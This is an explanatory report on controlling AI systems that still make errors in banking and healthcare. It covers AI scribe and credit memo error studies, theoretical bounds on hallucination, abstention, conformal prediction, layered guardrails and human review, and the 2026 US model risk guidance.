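# Governing AI systems that still make errors in finance and healthcare: human review, guardrails and monitoring

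## Why regulated firms deploy systems that make errors, and how they control them

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public programmes that pay for healthcare use artificial intelligence to judge loan applications, look for fraud and write up medical consultations, where mistakes have legal and human consequences. Some of these systems are statistical models, which use data about a person or company to estimate things such as the probability of default. Others are generative systems, which write text, usually with a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it). A third group, called agents, carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

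Developers can lower the error rate of these systems with better data and more testing, but all of them still make some mistakes. A *persistent model error* is one that still occurs at some rate after training, testing and correction, so the firm has to manage it in use. Banks also use a wider term, *model risk*, for the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. According to the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other bank regulators, even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff misapply it.

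### Two assistants and the errors they make

A bank's lending staff write a credit memo to set out the case for or against a loan to a company. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that can copy figures from the borrower's accounts into a standard format, pull out the conditions in existing loan contracts, compare the borrower with its peers and draft the memo. A credit officer corrects the draft and signs it.

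The hospital counterpart is the AI scribe. It records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs.

The credit memo often draws on a statistical score, which typically fails by making a wrong prediction. If the score gives companies a 2% chance of default, about two in a hundred should default, so a single default doesn't show that the score is wrong. The score is wrong if five in a hundred default, and the bank can learn that only from many loans and after a long wait.

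Generative systems make a different kind of error, the *hallucination*, which is a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

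An omission is harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to notice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, in which physicians rated 356 drafts of their own visit notes. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something from the conversation that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. To find a gap like that, a reviewer has to start from the recording, or from memory, and look for what is missing, because checking each sentence of the draft against the recording won't reveal it.

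The last kind of error is a wrong action by an agent. Mao and colleagues distinguish an assistant, which drafts or recommends, from an agent, which carries out the steps of a task itself. If the credit assistant could also update the borrower's file and send requests for documents, a misread figure would take effect before anyone read it. Here too, one error can cause another. Fox and colleagues found notes in which a scribe had recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it. An agent that booked tests from those notes would miss the tracing.

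A system's error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per document. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies. They then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each one against the official documents the agents had used. The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

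If a memo makes *n* claims and each is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the agent built on DeepSeek, with about 48 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.17%, that gives 43%, close to the 40% that Luo and colleagues observed. For OpenAI's Codex, with 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, it gives 68%, but the observed figure was 37%. Codex's errors were clustered, with an average of three in each memo that had any, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. Clustering helps a reviewer a little, since finding one error is a reason to look for more.

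The test used investment memos and measured whether their claims agreed with the filings, not whether they were true. Still, human checkers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they re-examined, and credit memos also contain many figures and claims from company accounts. A bank told that a system is "98% accurate" should ask how many claims each page contains, because more claims mean more errors at the same accuracy rate.

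### Why firms deploy them anyway

Hospitals use AI scribes to reduce paperwork. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on evaluating AI documentation, reports that US physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct patient care, and that nearly half have symptoms of burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes that month. The time savings look smaller. A study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, cited in the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, associated scribes with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours.

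Lenders deploy AI mainly for speed. First Internet Bank of Indiana used AI agents to cut compliance reviews for government-backed small business loans from eight to ten hours to under one, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS (*First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People*, 2026). It is less clear whether faster lending is better lending. *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Spiegel, 2026) reports that US banks that use AI more intensively tend to have higher returns on assets but also higher shares of problem loans. This is a correlation, and banks that are more willing to take risks may simply adopt AI sooner.

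None of this would justify a system that made an acceptable process unacceptable, so the firm needs to compare the system's errors with those people make in the same documents, rather than with perfection. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI scribe's notes on 97 patient visits with notes that specialists wrote from recordings of the same visits. Blinded reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but they preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%.

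That result is weakened because some of the study's authors worked for the scribe's maker, and because the physicians were writing up visits they had not attended, which may have made their notes worse than usual. A study at the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians on five standardised visits, and 30 blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Both studies favour people on accuracy, but they compared human notes with raw AI drafts. A hospital that buys a scribe is choosing between a draft that a doctor has corrected and a note that the same doctor writes alone, perhaps late in the evening, and either could turn out to be better.

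The kind of error matters as well as the number, because AI systems can make different kinds of errors from humans. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how a cardiology team's AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. That error won't lead to a wrong prescription, but plausible substitutions are more worrying. Fox and colleagues found a skin cream called Cetraben recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

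Errors also differ in how much harm they do and how easily someone can undo them. The physicians at UC Davis Health rated 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) as containing an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the other notes in the pilot resembled those, about 400 of its 7,545 drafts had such an error. The doctor can fix it with a few keystrokes before signing the draft, but after that the next clinician reads it as fact. If the doctors caught nine in ten, some 40 serious errors would still have entered patients' records. That remainder is the *residual risk*, the risk left after all controls have been applied.

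A bank eventually discovers a wrong approval when it loses money on the loan, but it may never discover a wrong refusal, because it does not find out whether the company it turned away would have repaid. A sensible firm will therefore tolerate a fairly high error rate where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and a much lower one where they are hidden or cannot be reversed.

### The life of a deployment

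Control starts with an inventory of every model in development or use, including each model's purpose and owner. A system missing from the inventory gets none of the later checks. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

The firm then assigns each system a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. The Federal Reserve's guidance bases the tier on how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to decide for itself how to treat the memo assistant. It is easy to set the tier too low. The memo assistant formally decides nothing, but its draft shapes the credit committee's decision if the committee reads only the memo.

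*Validation* is an assessment, usually before first use, of whether the model performs as expected and what its limits are. For the memo assistant, staff might run it on old loan files and check each figure against the accounts. The UC Davis pilot served as validation for a scribe. It showed that even quick checks compete with staff's other work. Organisers asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, and although a rating took a median of 38 seconds, most physicians completed fewer than the 20 requested.

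The next step is approval. The Federal Reserve accepts that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, so whoever approves the system also accepts that remaining risk. They should set conditions on its use, such as limiting it to certain loan types or clinics, or preventing it from sending anything unsupervised.

Once the system is live, the first controls to act are *guardrails*, automated checks or limits that block, correct or escalate an input, output or action. For example, one might recompute every ratio in the credit memo from the borrower's accounts, and another might hold back a visit note that lists a drug the transcript doesn't mention. The system may also *abstain* when its confidence is too low, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person.

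Human review comes next and takes one of two main forms. With a *human-in-the-loop*, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, as the doctor does by signing the note. With a *human-on-the-loop*, the system runs by itself while a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends the first for medium and high risks and the second for low ones, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials, where the system handles routine cases and flags unusual ones. Prior approval takes time, so firms do not use it everywhere. It also depends on limiting *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking.

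*Continuous monitoring* is the repeated measurement of a live system's inputs, outputs and results, with thresholds that trigger action. It is mainly used to detect *drift*, a change over time in the data, the setting or the model that alters performance. One measure at UC Davis was the share of words physicians changed in each draft note. The median was 9%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The unchanged notes are hard to interpret, because the drafts may have been good or the physicians may have stopped reading them.

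When monitoring or a complaint reveals a serious error, staff begin incident response. They contain the fault, trace other outputs it may have affected, correct the records and tell the people involved. If the fault is bad enough, the firm withdraws the system. This works only while staff can still do the work without it, and AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that long reliance on AI tools may erode clinicians' skills.

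### Who does what

In a bank, the business owner (for instance, the head of commercial lending) decides what the memo assistant is for and is accountable for the results. Independent risk staff validate the assistant and look for faults. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge", and it requires expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. Internal audit checks whether the other two groups did their jobs, without repeating the validation.

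A hospital divides the work differently. A clinical lead decides where the scribe fits into care and which uses are prohibited. A safety committee reviews the evidence and the incidents. At UC Davis, an AI Oversight Committee helped design the questions physicians answered about each draft. The manufacturer controls the product and its updates.

This last division causes problems. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, written by clinicians who ran another pilot, explains that the models are proprietary, so a hospital has to judge a scribe by its output. The hospital may not be able to get all the output data either. Because of technical problems, UC Davis could get the vendor's editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 individual notes. The law also doesn't always treat the vendor as a device manufacturer. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses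 wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 scribes in use in Britain's National Health Service, none of them regulated as a medical device. Banks that buy models have a similar problem, since vendors may withhold the code and data.

Responsibility falls on the person who signs off. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the concern that clinicians become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system.

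### What a firm does not know about its own errors

A bank may know from long experience that 3% of a certain class of borrower default, but not which ones will. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, variation that remains even when the probabilities are known, and banks have handled it for centuries by pricing the risk into loans and holding reserves. When the bank starts lending to a new kind of company, it may not know whether the default rate is 3% or 9%. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and includes both unmeasured rates and ways of failing that nobody has thought of. More evidence can reduce it, and until the bank has that evidence, the prudent response is to keep its exposure small.

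Much of the uncertainty about generative systems is epistemic, and the error rates reported for AI scribes show how large it can be. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31% of notes. When they reviewed a sample of the notes again under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Given the same evidence, the same AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Part of that spread comes from disagreement over what counts as an error, which more data will not settle. A hospital has to choose a standard first and then measure its error rate on its own patients.

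Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the controls work. Theoretical results can show that some guarantees are impossible however good the engineering, but only under certain assumptions. The text of the rules shows what regulators ask for, but not what firms do. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a reviewer or a warning, usually with volunteers who know they are being watched. Bench tests measure how many planted or known errors a guardrail catches, but are little guide to errors the testers didn't think of. Field trials give the most direct evidence of whether a control helps in a working clinic or bank, though they are few and often too short to catch rare harms. Observing deployed systems can reveal drift and slow failures, but their causes are hard to identify this way. Surveys give a rough count of organisations that say they have a control. Case reports prove that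 a given failure can happen, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

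## Theory: what can and cannot be guaranteed about error rates

The best-known theoretical result on whether a language model could ever stop hallucinating comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper proves that, under some conditions, a model's error rate cannot fall below a certain level, even if everything in its training data is true. The proof generalises one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

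### The lower bound on hallucination

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random but plausible false ones. The model takes the quiz indirectly. If it would write a statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, that counts as judging the statement true. Kalai and colleagues show that

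error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

The factor of two applies to both ways of failing the quiz. First, the model may give a false statement a probability above the threshold. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the quiz errors. Second, the model may give true statements probabilities below the threshold. A calibrated model writes below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in its training text. True statements can make up only a small part of that output, with a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|,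 because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be false. The doubling applies here too because training text makes up only half the quiz.

Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data do not contain the date, the model can do no better than a coin toss on the quiz. Its quiz error rate is then near one half and the bound is near 100%, so a model that has to name a date will almost always name a wrong one.

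Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on errors that depends on how often facts appear in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

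The "about" matters more than it seems to. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the full formula. With *N* training examples and a share *s* of facts seen once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this version, |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a million examples and *s* = 20%, the corrections subtract more than 12 percentage points, leaving a bound of about 8%. With 100 million examples, the bound is 18%. Any miscalibration lowers both bounds.

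The theorem assumes error-free training data, which favors the model because real data contain mistakes that it can repeat. The calibration assumption is the one that limits the result. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but later stages can make it larger.

A bank can't use either formula to calculate an error rate for its credit memo assistant, because it doesn't know what the vendor's training data contain and the assistant mostly copies figures from accounts it has been given instead of recalling facts. The general theorem covers misreadings as well as wrongly recalled facts, but the bound then depends on how well the best possible model of that type would do on the quiz, and nobody knows that for a commercial product. The theorem gives a good reason to expect hallucinations from a model that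 answers from memory, but the bank has to measure how many a particular product makes.

### Abstention as a way out

A model can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute and abstains on everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it is badly calibrated in the sense that δ measures. Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which are models that have had only pretraining.

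Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still hallucinate because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For the *Nature* version of their paper, they gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tested a simple remedy, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That looks like a good trade for a hospital, but it lowers the model's accuracy, which is the usual headline measure.

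They also told the models in advance what the penalty for a wrong answer would be. When it was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. Newer models may well do better, but progress isn't automatic. Kirichenko and colleagues, cited in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), found that models trained to reason were on average 24% worse at abstaining than comparable models without that training.

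Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. They show that calibration matters less than "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. Under the assumptions of the 2023 proof, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone will not prevent this. One of those assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, describes an AI scribe poorly. Nearly every sentence in a visit note is new, but the recording makes some sentences far more likely to be true than others.

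Another result seems more relevant to products. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model with limited memory that has to distinguish a list of arbitrary facts from a much larger number of plausible falsehoods. Even with perfect data, ideal training and the option of expressing doubt, the best use of that memory is to give every fact high confidence and some falsehoods the same high confidence. A stricter confidence threshold therefore can't remove those hallucinations without also refusing true facts. The limit eases when the system can look facts up instead of storing them, which favours tools that work from the borrower's accounts or the patient's record.

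Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that in some areas of formal logic, no computer program can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. A program that may abstain can avoid all errors, but in some classes of questions, all with definite answers, it must leave some unanswered. Imamura states that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of real error rates. Banks and hospitals face a more ordinary form of this trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions.

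### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* is a way to decide when a system should abstain. The system attaches a confidence score to each output, releases outputs with scores above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, also reduces risk.

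A buyer needs to know both risk and coverage, because a vendor can improve some headline figures by making its system answer fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that even withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate when that rate is measured as a share of all questions, although it improves no decisions. A bank choosing between two assistants should therefore compare their risk at the same coverage.

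If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, the gains and losses from answering determine the threshold for when to answer. Suppose a right answer gains one unit, an abstention gains nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* units. Answering is better than abstaining, on average, only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 90% when *L* is 9.

Scores are often inaccurate, so firms use data to set the threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a common method: run the system on unseen cases with known answers, and choose the most permissive threshold at which the error rate among answered cases meets the target. The error rate tends to be higher in use than on those cases, because chance variation in them affects which threshold is chosen. More careful methods require an upper confidence limit on the error rate,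 not just the observed rate, to meet the target.

Some targets are out of reach without a lot of referrals. Let μ be the system's error rate when it answers everything and α the target. In the best case every referral is a wrong answer. If the system refers a share *a* of all cases, the error rate among the rest is (μ − *a*)/(1 − *a*), and setting this equal to α gives

*a* = (μ − α)/(1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum as a first check on whether a target is feasible. A system that is wrong 2% of the time could in principle reach an error rate of 0.5% by referring 1.5% of its cases. One that is wrong 24% of the time has to refer at least 15.6% of its cases to reach 10%.

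Real systems refer many more cases because their scores rank cases imperfectly. If the score carries no information, the risk stays at 2% however many cases the system refers. Kotte tested six fairly small, openly available models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They were most overconfident where they were most often wrong, which is about the worst pattern for a firm that uses confidence to decide which cases a person should review.

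### Conformal prediction

Selective prediction gives one answer or none, whereas *conformal prediction* gives a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. For example, a hospital model might assign probabilities to possible diagnoses for patients who arrive short of breath. If the hospital wants a list that contains the true diagnosis 95% of the time, the tolerated miss rate α is 5%.

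1. The hospital collects *n* = 999 past patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, leaving out anyone whose data the developers used for training.
2. For each patient it computes an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave pneumonia 70% and the patient had pneumonia, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 950th. Suppose its value is 0.92.
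4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.92 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%.

If the model gives a new patient 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 9% for a blood clot in the lung, the list contains all three. For a clearer case it might contain only one. Writing *X* for the patient's data, *Y* for the true diagnosis and *C*(*X*) for the list, the guarantee is

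P(*Y* in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling among the lowest 950, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces lists too long to be useful.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be much higher for some groups. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one for 97% of the first group and 77% of the second, it is right for 873 plus 77 patients, or 950 in 1,000. The guarantee holds, but 23% of patients with rare conditions get a list that omits their diagnosis. A lender could have the same problem with self-employed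 applicants.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual without assumptions about the population. When patients differ on continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no past case is exactly like the new one. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), any method that promised strict coverage for every patient would have to give trivial answers, such as a list of every possible diagnosis.

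A hospital can instead calibrate separately for groups it names in advance, if it has enough confirmed cases in each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains how a single abstention threshold can also keep the average error rate below 10% while the rate on hard questions is far higher. More data will not remove that gap, because the threshold is set to control only the average.

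The 95% covers all lists together. Lists with a single diagnosis may be wrong more often, so the hospital can't rely on that figure if it lets the software act alone on them. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for generated text, separating control over a set of answers from control over the error rate among the answers a firm accepts. A visit note isn't a choice from a short list, so methods that control errors among released outputs are more useful for text. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) offers one, provided that the calibration cases are *exchangeable* with future ones, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would make no statistical difference.

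Drift breaks that condition. If the hospital calibrates its breathlessness model in summer and a new respiratory virus arrives in winter, the error scores rise and more than 5% of patients score above the 0.92 cut-off, but the software still displays "95%".

Kotte tested a severe version of this by calibrating thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's basic error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in failed on the same 14, at all seven settings tested, but when the data changed gradually it cut violations from 60% to 4%. A monitor that was given the correct answer for every case, including those where the system had withheld its answer, correctly certified none of the 16. Few firms could run such a monitor, least of all lenders,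 which never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, make the more general criticism that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty (chance variation), not epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). Their position paper favours rival methods, but they seem right on this point. The conformal guarantee handles chance variation well among cases like the old ones, but it depends on someone knowing that the new cases are like that.

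### How many clean cases show that errors are rare

Often a firm has no guarantee at all, just a test in which nothing went wrong. How much that proves depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

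Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If the firm checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the bound is 3/300, so it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To say the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without an error. A run of 100 cases without an error is weak evidence, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce one 37% of the time. One error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the firm then needs about 470 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

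These numbers mean that firms cannot test many of the claims they would like to make. The UC Davis scribe pilot produced 7,545 drafts. If physicians had checked every draft and found no errors, the result would have supported a claim that the error rate was below 1 in 2,500. Checking 30,000 drafts would take about 317 hours at the pilot's median of 38 seconds each, which is only enough time for a quick look.

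The rule also assumes that the checker never misses an error. If the checker notices only half of them, a clean sample limits the rate of *noticed* errors to 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate doubles, and 300 clean cases support only "below 2%". The rule further assumes that errors are independent. If the 300 notes come from ten doctors and the scribe fails on one particular accent, each doctor's notes tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the sample is worth little more than ten independent notes. And if only 30 of the 300 consultations used an interpreter, the test supports only "below 10%" for patients who need one.

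A major update to the model resets the count to zero unless the firm has reason to think the old results still apply.

### What layers of controls leave behind

Since firms can rarely show that a model's own error rate is low enough, they add controls. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. An automated guardrail catches 80% of the errors, and staff correct them. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors in tests then reads the remaining outputs.

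| | Reviewer and guardrail fail independently | Both miss the same hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught by the guardrail | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Reaching the reviewer | 400 | 400 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 240 (60%) | 120 (30%) |
| Remaining | 160 | 280 |

Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 errors, and that a first control would miss 20% of them and a human reviewer 40%. If the two controls fail independently, 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 160 errors remain. If they tend to miss the same cases, the reviewer might catch only 30% of the 400 errors that get past the first control, leaving 280, or 75% more.

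A reviewer's catch rate can fall after a guardrail is added, even if the reviewer works just as well as before. Suppose 1,500 of 2,000 errors are easy to catch, like a drug that nobody mentioned, and 500 are hard, like a plausible but wrong dose. The reviewer catches 72% of the easy errors and 24% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If a guardrail first catches 1,450 of the easy errors but only 150 of the hard ones, 50 easy and 350 hard errors reach the reviewer. At the same rates, the reviewer catches 36 of the easy ones and 84 of the hard ones, which is 120 out of 400, or 30%.

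So a firm that knows only the two separate catch rates knows rather little about how many errors will remain. With rates of 80% and 60%, the number could be anywhere from zero, if the reviewer catches everything the guardrail misses, to 400, if the reviewer catches only errors the guardrail would also have caught.

Vendors tend to assume that their checks fail independently. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a six-layer product from their company, FlowX.AI, and treat the rate of escaping errors as the layers' miss rates multiplied together. Yet they explain that a language model used as a checker shares the blind spots of the model it checks. They therefore add checks that use no language model, such as searching the source document for each extracted figure or testing whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. This is sensible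 and probably makes the failures less alike, but it doesn't make them independent. Searching the source for each extracted figure can't reveal a figure that the system left out, and figures taken from the wrong year's accounts will still match their source.

### False alarms

Guardrails also flag correct outputs. If the guardrail in the example flags 5% of the 98,000 correct outputs, it raises 4,900 false alarms in addition to the 1,600 true ones. About three in four flags are then false, even though a vendor could truthfully say that the guardrail catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct outputs.

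When the model improves, a smaller share of the guardrail's flags are real. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same guardrail raises 160 true alarms and 4,990 false ones, so only about 3% of its flags are real. Staff who have learned that flags are nearly always wrong may start to dismiss them. In the original 2% example, if staff wrongly dismiss one true flag in ten, another 160 errors get through, which doubles the total in the independent case from 160 to 320.

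The 93,500 outputs without flags contain 400 errors, so a reviewer encounters about one error in every 234 outputs. It is hard to keep reading closely when errors are that rare.

A firm could audit outputs that have passed both controls to find out which column of the table applies to it, but the sample has to be large. It should expect two or three errors among 1,500 outputs if the failures are independent and about four if they overlap as much as in the example, which is too close to tell apart. Among 10,000 outputs, it should expect about 16 if they are independent and 28 if they overlap. An easier way is to collect 100 real errors that have already slipped past the guardrail, mix them into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer finds. The reviewer should find about 60 if the failures are independent and about 30 if they overlap.

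## What financial regulators ask for in writing

Most of what US banking regulators ask for goes back to a guidance letter of April 2011. They replaced it in 2026 with a version that leaves out generative AI. None of them requires a bank to test its reviewers by planting errors in their work and counting how many they find.

### The 2011 guidance

The 2011 letter, known as SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017. An opinion column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, and too few people inside the banks could challenge them.

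Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. For a score that predicts loan defaults, staff who had not built it would first examine its design and data (conceptual soundness). While the score was in use, they would check whether it still worked as customers and markets changed (ongoing monitoring). They would also compare its predictions with the defaults that occurred (outcomes analysis). All three parts were subject to effective challenge. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year.

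Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for a default score, because the score is a number and lenders eventually learn which loans defaulted. Repayment records reveal little about a credit memo's accuracy, because a borrower may repay a loan even if the memo misstated the borrower's debts, so someone has to check the memo against the borrower's accounts.

SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but banks treated it as more than that. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule.

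### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. They kept validation, effective challenge and monitoring, but changed the definition of a model, which banks the guidance is meant for, and the consequences for a bank that doesn't follow it.

The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The new one covers only "complex" methods, drops the word "mathematical", and excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software. A guardrail that recomputes every ratio in a credit memo is simple arithmetic, so it isn't a model. The guidance therefore doesn't cover how to validate it, even though a bank may rely on it more than on any human reader.

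The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for adverse consequences, but the Federal Reserve now writes of "adverse financial consequences". If a bank wrongly turns away a sound company, the company is harmed, but the bank may lose very little. Fair-lending law covers some of these cases, but the new wording gives model risk teams less reason to look for them.

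The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They expect it to be relevant to smaller banks only if their models are unusually complex or widely used, or if they do business outside ordinary community banking. First Internet Bank of Indiana, which uses AI agents for compliance reviews, has far less than $30 billion in assets.

How closely a bank scrutinizes each model depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output, measured for instance by the size of a loan portfolio) and purpose. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk rank higher. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

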